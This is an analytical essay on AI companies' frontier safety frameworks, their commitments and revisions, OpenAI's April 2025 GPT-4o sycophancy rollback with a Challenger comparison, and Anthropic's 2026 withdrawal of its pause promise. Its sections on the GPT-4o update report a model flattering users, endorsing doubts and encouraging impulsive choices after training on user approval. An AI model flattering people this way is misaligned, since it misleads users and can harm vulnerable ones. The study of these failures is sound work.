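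Cohere's choices are difficult to explain as imitation. A company copying for appearances would have included the nuclear threshold, since its models were unlikely to reach it and it could make the commitment without restricting its work. Cohere instead wrote about the problems its customers have. Magic is a better example of copying. The startup builds coding tools, but it listed biological weapons among its possible concerns, along with "autonomous replication and adaptation", a term METR's 2023 proposal used for models' ability to acquire resources and copy themselves. Those concerns could still be relevant to Magic, because a model trained mainly to write code can pick up other knowledge, so the list is not conclusive evidence of imitation.

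The vocabulary also shows signs of borrowing. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, the same scale as in OpenAI's first framework. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" is close to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Companies seem to have consulted their peers' policies when writing their own, though the similar wording doesn't show why they decided to write one.

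### Copying, colleagues or governments

Copying under uncertainty only partly explains the early spread. OpenAI followed Anthropic within three months, at a time when nobody knew how to show that a model was safe. However, it adopted only the general idea, using a scorecard of risk categories instead of safety levels. Until 2025 no company had reported a model that crossed one of the higher thresholds, so later adopters could see that their peers had frameworks but not whether the frameworks did any good.

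Government pressure explains the timing of the main wave much better than imitation does. Nine companies published their first framework after the Seoul summit, at least seven of them in the first three months of 2025, around the February summit in Paris that the Seoul commitments had set as the deadline. If each company had picked a date at random from the ten months after Seoul, the chance of seven or more falling in the last three would be about 0.4 percent. Labs copying each other can also produce a rush, but that wouldn't explain why it happened around the Paris summit.

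An earlier request came in September 2023, when the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies for their safety policies. Six replied publicly on 27 October, as the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* announced. The request covered nine areas, the first of which was "responsible capability scaling". Amazon, Meta and Microsoft replied, but none published a full framework until they faced a deadline specifically for frameworks. Neither this request nor the later one carried a penalty, but both were coercive pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, because large AI companies depend on governments' goodwill.

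The content of the frameworks, though, came from a small professional network. METR credited much of its proposal to Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, and thanked Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, for help with the framing. METR has since run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* contains sample drafts and advice for companies. Another outside safety organization helped write G42's framework.

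Even the opposition came from the same circle. The people arguing over whether labs should adopt these policies were reading and answering one another on the discussion site LessWrong, where the index page *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023) lists essays by Christiano and Karnofsky beside "RSPs are pauses done right" and "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong".

Normative pressure therefore came first, and coercive pressure followed. When METR published its proposal, it could already point to a speech by Donelan and a press release from a California state senator that discussed responsible scaling. Researchers had supplied the idea, officials took it up, and the officials' requests then spread it to companies with few ties to the researchers. Most of the companies with later frameworks were responding to a government that had taken up the same idea, although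 their frameworks can look like copies of Anthropic's.

On this account, the first adopters would have published something without the Seoul summit, and most of the later ones would not have. The first part is secure, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published before the summit. The second part is a guess, but a fairly good one, because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks long after they replied to Donelan.

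### Companies that promised and did not publish

Of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, METR lists six without a framework: Mistral, Inflection AI, Zhipu, the Chinese startups 01.AI and Minimax, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM and Samsung published related documents that METR does not count as full frameworks. The signatories had publicly promised two governments that they would publish frameworks by a set date, and twelve of them have full ones, including the three that already had one.

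Imitation does not easily explain why some companies still had no framework. By March 2025 these companies could see twelve examples, most of them from larger and better-known companies, and METR was offering drafts. A company that wanted only to look respectable could have adapted one in a few weeks.

Strategy is the better explanation in at least one case, Inflection's. Most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024, two months before it signed the commitments, and a company that no longer competes at the frontier gains little from a policy on frontier models. Mistral, by contrast, is still in business. The Future of Life Institute, which is not neutral because it campaigns for tighter control of AI, ranked Mistral last of nine companies and reported that its leaders often play down or dismiss catastrophic risks. Signing the commitments did not lead Mistral's managers to adopt the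 professional outlook that produced the frameworks.

The Chinese companies answer to a different government. Zhipu's chief executive spoke at Seoul of the "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety", but the company had no published framework two years later. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents give Chinese firms better baseline accountability than Western companies on some measures. Chinese companies are probably under coercive pressure too, but to do things other than publish safety frameworks, as Beckert's argument would allow.

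### Did labs want to head off regulation?

A lab acting strategically might publish a framework to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary, or to make any law resemble what the lab already does. These aims need separate tests, because a lab with the second aim might want a law.

There is good evidence that the frameworks were meant to shape regulation. METR hoped that voluntary policies would be a testbed for later rules, and Anthropic said it wanted its policy to be useful to policymakers. Legislators did borrow from the frameworks. METR's December comparison prints passages from the European Union's code of practice and a California statute next to the companies' words, and the code and the statute both call for capability thresholds or tiers of risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that US state bills that mirrored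 industry practice became law while stricter ones failed. Companies that already had frameworks therefore had less to change than they would have under the stricter bills.

But a policy can benefit a company without having been designed to do so. Stated intentions are little help, since a company trying to avoid a law would not say so. In October 2023, METR added a sentence saying that it did not intend these policies as a substitute for regulation, after readers worried that it would be seen as arguing the opposite. That sentence is evidence of METR's aims, but the labs' aims may have been different.

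The timing of publication is more useful evidence. If companies publish frameworks to prevent laws, they should publish most when a law looks likely and lose interest when the threat fades. The US threat faded in January 2025, when President Trump took office and rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their frameworks in the following weeks anyway. They may have had Europe in mind, where officials were still drafting the code of practice, and documents like these take months to prepare. Still, if the four companies had been worried mainly about US laws, they could easily have dropped the project.

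The Future of Life Institute's 2026 reviewers found that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI took positions on legislation that did not match their leaders' reassuring public statements on safety. A strategic lab would behave this way, which is a reason to suspect that labs use existing frameworks as lobbying material. The first adopters probably wanted to shape future rules, in addition to having a professional motive. For the companies that published in February 2025, a simpler explanation is that they had promised to publish by then.

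### The White House commitments

The best evidence on whether companies keep their safety commitments concerns an earlier set of promises, which seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have internal and external testers attack their models before release, protect the model weights, and report on capabilities and risks.

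In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text. They then searched what each company had published through 2024. Two researchers independently judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

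The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple met four. Companies did best where a promise was easy or profitable. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which is also advertising. The commitment on watermarking AI-made sound and images had an average of 92 percent, partly because half the companies made no such models and received the points automatically. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none received full marks.)

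A company can score low without having broken its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. Scores based on public documents can also be too generous. Google was one of only two companies to earn the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, because its documents describe safety assessments before launch. Yet staff who assessed Bard in March 2023 concluded that it was not ready, and Google launched it anyway.

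The differences between companies are more informative than the average. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' trade association, averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies 41 percent. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent, although both groups had at least 15 months to publish something. In 1983 the sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker found that the characteristics of American cities predicted which ones adopted civil service reforms early, but not which adopted them late, once cities were expected to have them. The White House scores fit this well. The first group promised things close to what its members were already doing, and the second signed because the first had. Nobody measured what any of the companies would have done without signing, so the commitments may have had very little effect even on the high scorers.

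### What the frameworks commit companies to

A separate assessment scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. One researcher scored each area first, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". The assessment covered only the text of the frameworks and used the version of Anthropic's policy in force before February 2026.

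The next table sets these scores beside METR's count of elements and the White House results of Wang and colleagues.

| Company | METR elements (of 9) | Framework score (%) | White House score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34 | 80 |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33 | 83 |
| G42 | 9 | 24 | Did not sign |
| Meta | 9 | 21 | 67 |
| Google DeepMind (Google) | 9 | 20 | 77 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18 | 73 |
| Amazon | 8 | 18 | 67 |
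| xAI | 6 | 16 | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16 | 50 |
| Magic | 7 | 11 | Did not sign |
| Naver | 5 | 10 | Did not sign |
| Cohere | 4 | 8 | 43 |

The range of scores matters more than how low they are, because the standard is deliberately ambitious and other industries took decades to reach it. Six frameworks contain every element on METR's list, yet their scores run from 18 to 34 percent. They differ in how much detail they give outsiders for judging whether the company has kept its commitments.

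A company that took the strongest passage on each point from its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median of 18. If labs were copying one another to learn what works, they would probably have copied more of those passages. The gap is widest in governance, where the best available passages would have scored 75 percent and the median framework scored 20. Banks and airlines have long had risk officers, risk committees and internal auditors, so a lack of know-how is a poor explanation for the gap. A risk officer with real authority can delay a release, and only Anthropic's framework clearly had such a position. Labs were much slower to borrow the parts that restrict managers than the parts that make a framework recognizable.

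This is roughly what Meyer and Rowan predicted, that organizations would adopt similar formal structures but differ in their actual arrangements. The pattern would also suit a strategic company that wanted credit for having a framework while giving up as little freedom as possible.

### Promises that weakened

Two companies revised their frameworks while the assessment was under way, and both made some promises harder to check. In its draft of February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the final version, from August, it says only that it "may" give outside teams unredacted copies of its publications. The draft also promised to notify law enforcement immediately, but the final version makes this optional. The final version also dropped the draft's specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds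 for cyberattacks.

The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, is broader than the second but vaguer. It adds sections on manipulation and on models that work against their developers' intentions. The second version's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example, while the third version's refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. The second version named three councils that oversaw the policy, and the third refers to an "appropriate governance function" instead. The third version also allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

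Neither company gave a clear reason for these changes, whereas Anthropic explained at length why it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally in 2026. A company can have good reasons for rewriting a threshold, such as learning that it measured the wrong thing, and its internal practice may be stricter than its public text. Google DeepMind, for example, could have moved its numbers to an internal document. But most of these edits changed sentences so that outsiders could no longer hold them against the company. Under the momentum model, the old wording should have survived until someone had a reason to remove it. Someone evidently had one, and xAI's may have been that its new AI model already exceeded the threshold.

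### Late and missing system cards

System cards are the easiest safety promise to check, since anyone can see whether one exists on the day of release.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days, but did not publish a model card until 16 April. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

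OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model was not a frontier model and did not need one. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without a system card, although it had promised in its draft framework to share test results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous abilities. xAI published the results on 20 August, six weeks after releasing the model.

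OpenAI's reply is the most defensible, because the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier, and OpenAI had stronger models than GPT-4.1. Google's reply is weaker, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best models in the world and an "experimental" label does not change what free users can do with it. Google had used the same label for Bard two years earlier. xAI had no such excuse, and outsiders cannot check a company's tests if it does not publish the results.

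These cases fit the theory of decoupling badly, although they resemble it. Meyer and Rowan expected the ceremonial document to appear on time while the practice behind it lagged. At Google and xAI, if the companies' accounts are accurate, the tests came first and the document came late. The delay probably happened because product teams set the release date and nobody had the authority to hold the launch until the card was ready. That is a problem of routine, which a company could fix by adding one line to its release checklist. A lab that cared only about appearances would have fixed it already, because publishing a thin card on release day takes little work and prevents weeks of bad press.

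### When paper changes practice

Defenders of the frameworks reply that companies often adopt written policies before they change their practices. Boxenbaum and Jonsson noted that American employers responded to equal employment laws in that order. METR made a similar argument in 2023. It expected the first policies to be rough, and thought their value would come from the experience of running the tests and from the people who learned to run them.

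There is some evidence that the frameworks affected what companies did. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. That July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the "High" threshold for biology and added safeguards before release. Both companies did extra work that their frameworks had described in advance. They might have taken precautions anyway, but without a written threshold, staff would have had no fixed point at which to say that the precautions were due.

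Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel grades companies about every six months on mostly unchanged indicators. Of the eight companies it graded at both the start and end of this period, only Meta improved its overall grade, while OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek fell. Two new indicators, on military use and harmful incidents, may account for part of the decline. The reviewers also found that xAI had no procedure connecting its thresholds to release decisions, so a model could cross a threshold without xAI having to respond.

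Anthropic and OpenAI, which provide the clearest examples of companies following their written policies, had also assigned specific people to apply them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves training and deployment decisions. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and recommends what to do, although the company's leaders can decide without it.

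## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's framework deals with severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. In April 2025 the company released an update that made ChatGPT far too agreeable, a fault outside these categories. Researchers call this sycophancy, which includes flattery but also endorsing people's doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions.

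The update changed GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday, and complaints started at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times reconstruction (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

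OpenAI published two explanations of the update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out that week and blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback, an explanation that the commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called "paper thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), is longer and covers the whole process, from training to the decision to launch.

### Training the update

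OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, staff train a base model on examples of ideal answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, several reward signals rate the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

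Teams usually test small changes separately and then combine them. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, among others. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

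This can happen without a mistake in any single test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a candid answer 5 points above a flattering one, and that each of three changes shifts the gap 2 points towards the flattering answer. A team that tests one change will see the candid answer win by 3 points. With two changes, it still wins by 1. With all three, the flattering answer wins by 1, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

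### The evidence at the launch decision

OpenAI checked its candidate models in four ways. Offline tests used fixed sets of questions to measure mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experts on the staff talked to the models at length, which the company calls a "vibe check". Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, though mainly to track progress. An A/B test gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

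Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many versions of the update and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to come back the next day, according to four employees. But the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off.

| Information | Result | Part in the decision |
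|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good | Counted in favour of launch |
| Safety tests | No reported obstacle | Could have blocked the launch |
| A/B tests | Users liked the update and returned more often | Decisive |
| Expert testers | The model felt slightly off | Considered and overruled |
| Research on mirroring and emotional reliance | Not yet part of launch reviews | None |

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so its staff had to decide whether some experts' impressions justified holding back an update with good scores. They launched it because users in the A/B test had liked it.

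The A/B test deserved less weight than OpenAI gave it. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test measured the same kind of ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test for the same reason.

Bayes' rule can illustrate how much the experts' unease should have counted. Suppose, using invented numbers, an update has a 10 percent chance of being too flattering. A flattering update does well in the A/B test with probability 0.9, and a sound one with probability 0.7. Experts feel uneasy about a flattering update with probability 0.6, and about a sound one with probability 0.15. A good A/B result multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.9/0.7, raising the chance to 12.5 percent. The experts' unease then multiplies the odds by 4, raising the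 chance to about 36 percent. Whenever flattery makes a good A/B result more likely, that result cannot offset a warning about flattery.

### A procedure without a test for flattery

The momentum model requires a specific routine, and OpenAI has published the one it used in this case. The procedure measured ability, some kinds of safety and users' approval, but not sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it. The procedure could therefore produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody wanted one. A researcher had described the risk of sycophancy in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's failure to adopt its competitor's test counts slightly against the imitation model.

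The final decision, however, was made by people with the authority to delay the update, who heard an objection and overruled it. The routine made that objection look weak. Managers had tests that could block a launch for some faults, but no rule for what to do when experts were uneasy and the scores were good, so anyone who wanted a delay would have had to defend a feeling against several sets of numbers. Other people in the same posts would quite possibly have launched the update too, which would be consistent with the momentum model, though there is no way to check.

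### The comparison with Challenger

The best-known study of an organization's procedures overriding engineers' doubts is *The Challenger Launch Decision*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2016, first published in 1996). On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle Challenger's booster motors, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. They feared that cold would harden the rubber O-rings that sealed the motors' joints. Vaughan writes that NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers left the conference call to discuss it. When the company's vice president of engineering hesitated, a superior asked him to put on his "management hat" instead of his engineering one. Four managers then voted, without the engineers, to launch. It was 36°F at the launch pad the next morning. The shuttle was destroyed 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven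 crew members died.

Vaughan had expected to find "amoral, calculating managers", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but the records mostly showed people following NASA's rules. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains the decision by three conditions:

- **Normalization of deviance.** Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, which the design did not allow for. Engineers examined the damage, judged it tolerable and flew again. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal.
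- **A culture of production.** NASA stopped flights for clear threats, but its schedule and budget left no room for a thorough study of ambiguous ones.
- **Structural secrecy.** Senior officials depended on project teams for their information, so they could miss how serious a problem was even if nobody hid it.

OpenAI's case is most like Challenger in the kind of evidence managers would accept. Vaughan also wrote the chapter on the two shuttle disasters in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). NASA normally required engineers to prove that a flight was safe, but on the night before the Challenger launch they had to prove it was unsafe. "I had no data to quantify it," said Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers. NASA lacked good data on how cold affected the O-rings because it had already classed O-ring damage as an acceptable risk and given other problems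 priority. OpenAI's testers similarly had no sycophancy score to set against the A/B results, because the company had not yet added a sycophancy test to its launch reviews.

The normalization of deviance fits OpenAI less well. NASA recorded O-ring damage for years and formally accepted it before flight after flight. OpenAI had talked about sycophancy for some time, and Altman later wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, so standards may have slipped over a few months. But nobody has shown that reviewers noticed flattery in an earlier version, studied it and approved it. They were not measuring it, which is a simpler explanation for why the update was released.

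Structural secrecy does not fit either, because by OpenAI's account the people who made the decision knew about the testers' doubts. At NASA, two managers who had taken part in the conference call spoke to the shuttle program manager that night without mentioning the engineers' concerns. Thiokol's engineers had also made a formal recommendation and named the part that might fail, whereas no public account describes an OpenAI tester asking for a delay. OpenAI could also withdraw its product in a day, which made it more reasonable to launch with some doubts, although withdrawing an update does not help anyone who has already acted on its advice.

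### Engagement as the goal

The strategy model offers a less innocent explanation, that OpenAI released HH because it kept people coming back. The best evidence comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told them that in early 2023 OpenAI had hired a company to measure how often people used the chatbot, which was "controversial at the time" among researchers. By April 2025, when Turley oversaw the update, OpenAI treated the share of users who returned each day or week as an important measure of success. In its own account, OpenAI mentions only "usage patterns".

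OpenAI also had reason to distrust this measure. In autumn 2024 its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, but the finding still meant that returning often was a poor sign that people were benefiting.

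The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's commercial goal of getting people to return influenced what it measured, and that the flattery was an unintended result. On the Monday after the release, the teams behind ChatGPT met in an improvised war room to find out what had gone wrong, and concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. If they had planned the flattery, they would not have needed to look for its cause. The quick withdrawal of the update is weaker evidence, because a company that cared only about engagement might also have withdrawn an update that was embarrassing it in public.

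OpenAI made its clearest calculation when it withdrew the update. It went back to GG, a version from late March that was one of the updates Altman described as too sycophantic. GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains, so it seems to have accepted some flattery to keep them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. The cases do not establish how many people a less agreeable version would have protected, but they are a reason to doubt that going back to GG solved the problem.

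### Testers against the product team

According to three employees, the Model Behavior team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The team thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised people extravagantly. OpenAI described a much vaguer warning, saying that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style.

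Overruling a specific and correct warning is worse than overruling a vague one, so the difference between the accounts matters. A company defending its decision has a motive to describe the warning as vague, and the people who lost the argument have a motive to call it clear. The accounts may also differ because one describes a discussion on Slack and the other describes formal test findings.

Allison's rule that the positions people take depend on the jobs they hold works better here than it did for Altman's dismissal. The people responsible for tone objected to the tone, and a product team that tracked daily use favoured the version that increased daily use. But there is little sign of bargaining. Nobody has described a concession or an ally on either side, or said publicly who made the final decision. The Model Behavior team had spent years making ChatGPT warmer, so its members may have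 shared the product team's goals but disagreed about what the evidence meant. OpenAI later changed course because users complained, and there is no evidence that the testers had gained power by then.

### Promised changes and later launches

In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, hallucination and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, if necessary on experts' judgement alone, even when A/B tests looked good. This is the most important promise because it covers the exact situation the company had faced in April. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before launches, let some users volunteer to try versions early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

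At its next major release, OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, gives the new default model a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

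OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. If the test results came from a similar score, the company was again judging a model partly on what it had trained the model to do well. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that the improvement was large, but warns that training against a visible fault can make the fault subtler without removing it.

A similar gap soon appeared elsewhere. OpenAI had named emotional over-reliance as a concern in May, but it released GPT-5 without a finished test for it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from October, reports what happened when the company later ran new tests on the August version of the default model. The scores are the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules:

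| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low scores do not mean that the August version failed half or more of such conversations in ordinary use. But they show that the launch review had again missed a known kind of problem because the test for it was not ready. Cyert and March would have expected OpenAI's remedy to stay close to the symptom, as it did when the company added a test for the fault that had just embarrassed it.

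The commercial pressure also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with people. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

NASA's experience suggests checking who controls a new safety rule. Vaughan recounts that after Challenger the agency made many of the changes investigators had recommended, but its local safety offices still got their money from the activities they oversaw. In its May account, OpenAI did not say who could block a launch over behaviour, or whether that person would be independent of the product team. Outsiders also cannot count updates that a company quietly delays. OpenAI shelved a model in autumn 2026, but that model had done poorly in alignment tests, so the case does not show what the company would do if the scores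 were good and only the testers were worried.

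## Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment, February 2026

OpenAI's promises after the GPT-4o update put individual launches at risk. Anthropic's 2023 promise to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind was potentially much more expensive to keep. Anthropic withdrew it on 24 February 2026, having never paused training under it.

### The promise and its exceptions

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 statement for the British government, Anthropic said that it was adopting its Responsible Scaling Policy "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable part. Under this commitment, Anthropic would stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could build them faster than it could comply with the safety procedures for their level.

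The policy always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organization GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In October 2024 it extended the exception to cases where any competitor had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

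Anthropic put this exception in a footnote. On the first page of the 2024 policy, it still described the document as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection, and many people thought the commitment to pause was unconditional.

Anthropic loosened the policy twice more in 2025, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. On 14 May it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which covers theft of a model's weights. Until then, Anthropic had to guard against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. After the change, it no longer had to guard against any sophisticated insider, or any insider working for a state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first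 model it protected at level 3.

Anthropic argued that someone seeking a biological weapon would more easily trick a model into helping than steal it, and that few employees could carry out a theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it only when the standard was about to apply. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid the burden of complying, or its staff may not have examined the wording closely until they had to meet it. There is some support for the second explanation. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of such policies and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, says that staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required protection against skilled engineers with authorized access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available.

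Anthropic did take smaller rules seriously. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. In the same update, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six.

### Version 3.0

In the February 2026 version, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its level 3 protections regardless. Protection against theft by state-backed attackers is now only a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic said it could not commit to following it alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

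Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to plan for strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it plans for weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous,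 and stronger models are available by the time such trials end.

Anthropic also introduced Risk Reports on its models, which it publishes every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding public goals. If the danger from competitors' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

The policy's remaining promises about competitors are in Appendix A and mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

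| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
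| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises covers the most likely situation, in which a competitor is a few months behind and outsiders don't know how good its safeguards are. The promise to match safe competitors will also rarely apply, because it requires evidence about every competitor. If each of five competitors had an 80 percent chance of providing that evidence, independently of the others, the chance of all five doing so would be about 33 percent. Karnofsky thinks this part of the policy signals Anthropic's intentions and does little good or harm.

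Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in other situations, and in version 3.4 it says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where Appendix A does not apply. Outsiders could hardly show that Anthropic had failed to do so. Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. It also clarified that its threshold for automated AI research depends on the overall rate of progress. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if that rate was steady or falling, even if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be.

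### A game between two labs

A simple game makes the argument about one lab pausing alone more precise. Two labs each decide whether to pause or continue, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented, with lab A's listed first. The payoff from continuing while the other lab pauses is *x*.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, *x* |
| **A continues** | *x*, 0 | 2, 2 |

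If *x* is 5, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by continuing, whether or not the other pauses, so both continue and receive 2 instead of the 4 they would receive if both paused. Promising to pause if the other lab does would not help, because each lab would gain by breaking the promise once the other had paused.

If *x* is 3, a lab prefers to pause when the other pauses and to continue when the other continues. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If a lab thinks the other will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so it should pause if *p* is greater than 2/3. Conditional promises can work, because neither lab wants to break its promise if it trusts the other to keep its own. But two labs that each put the chance at 50 percent will both continue, even though they would be better off if both paused.

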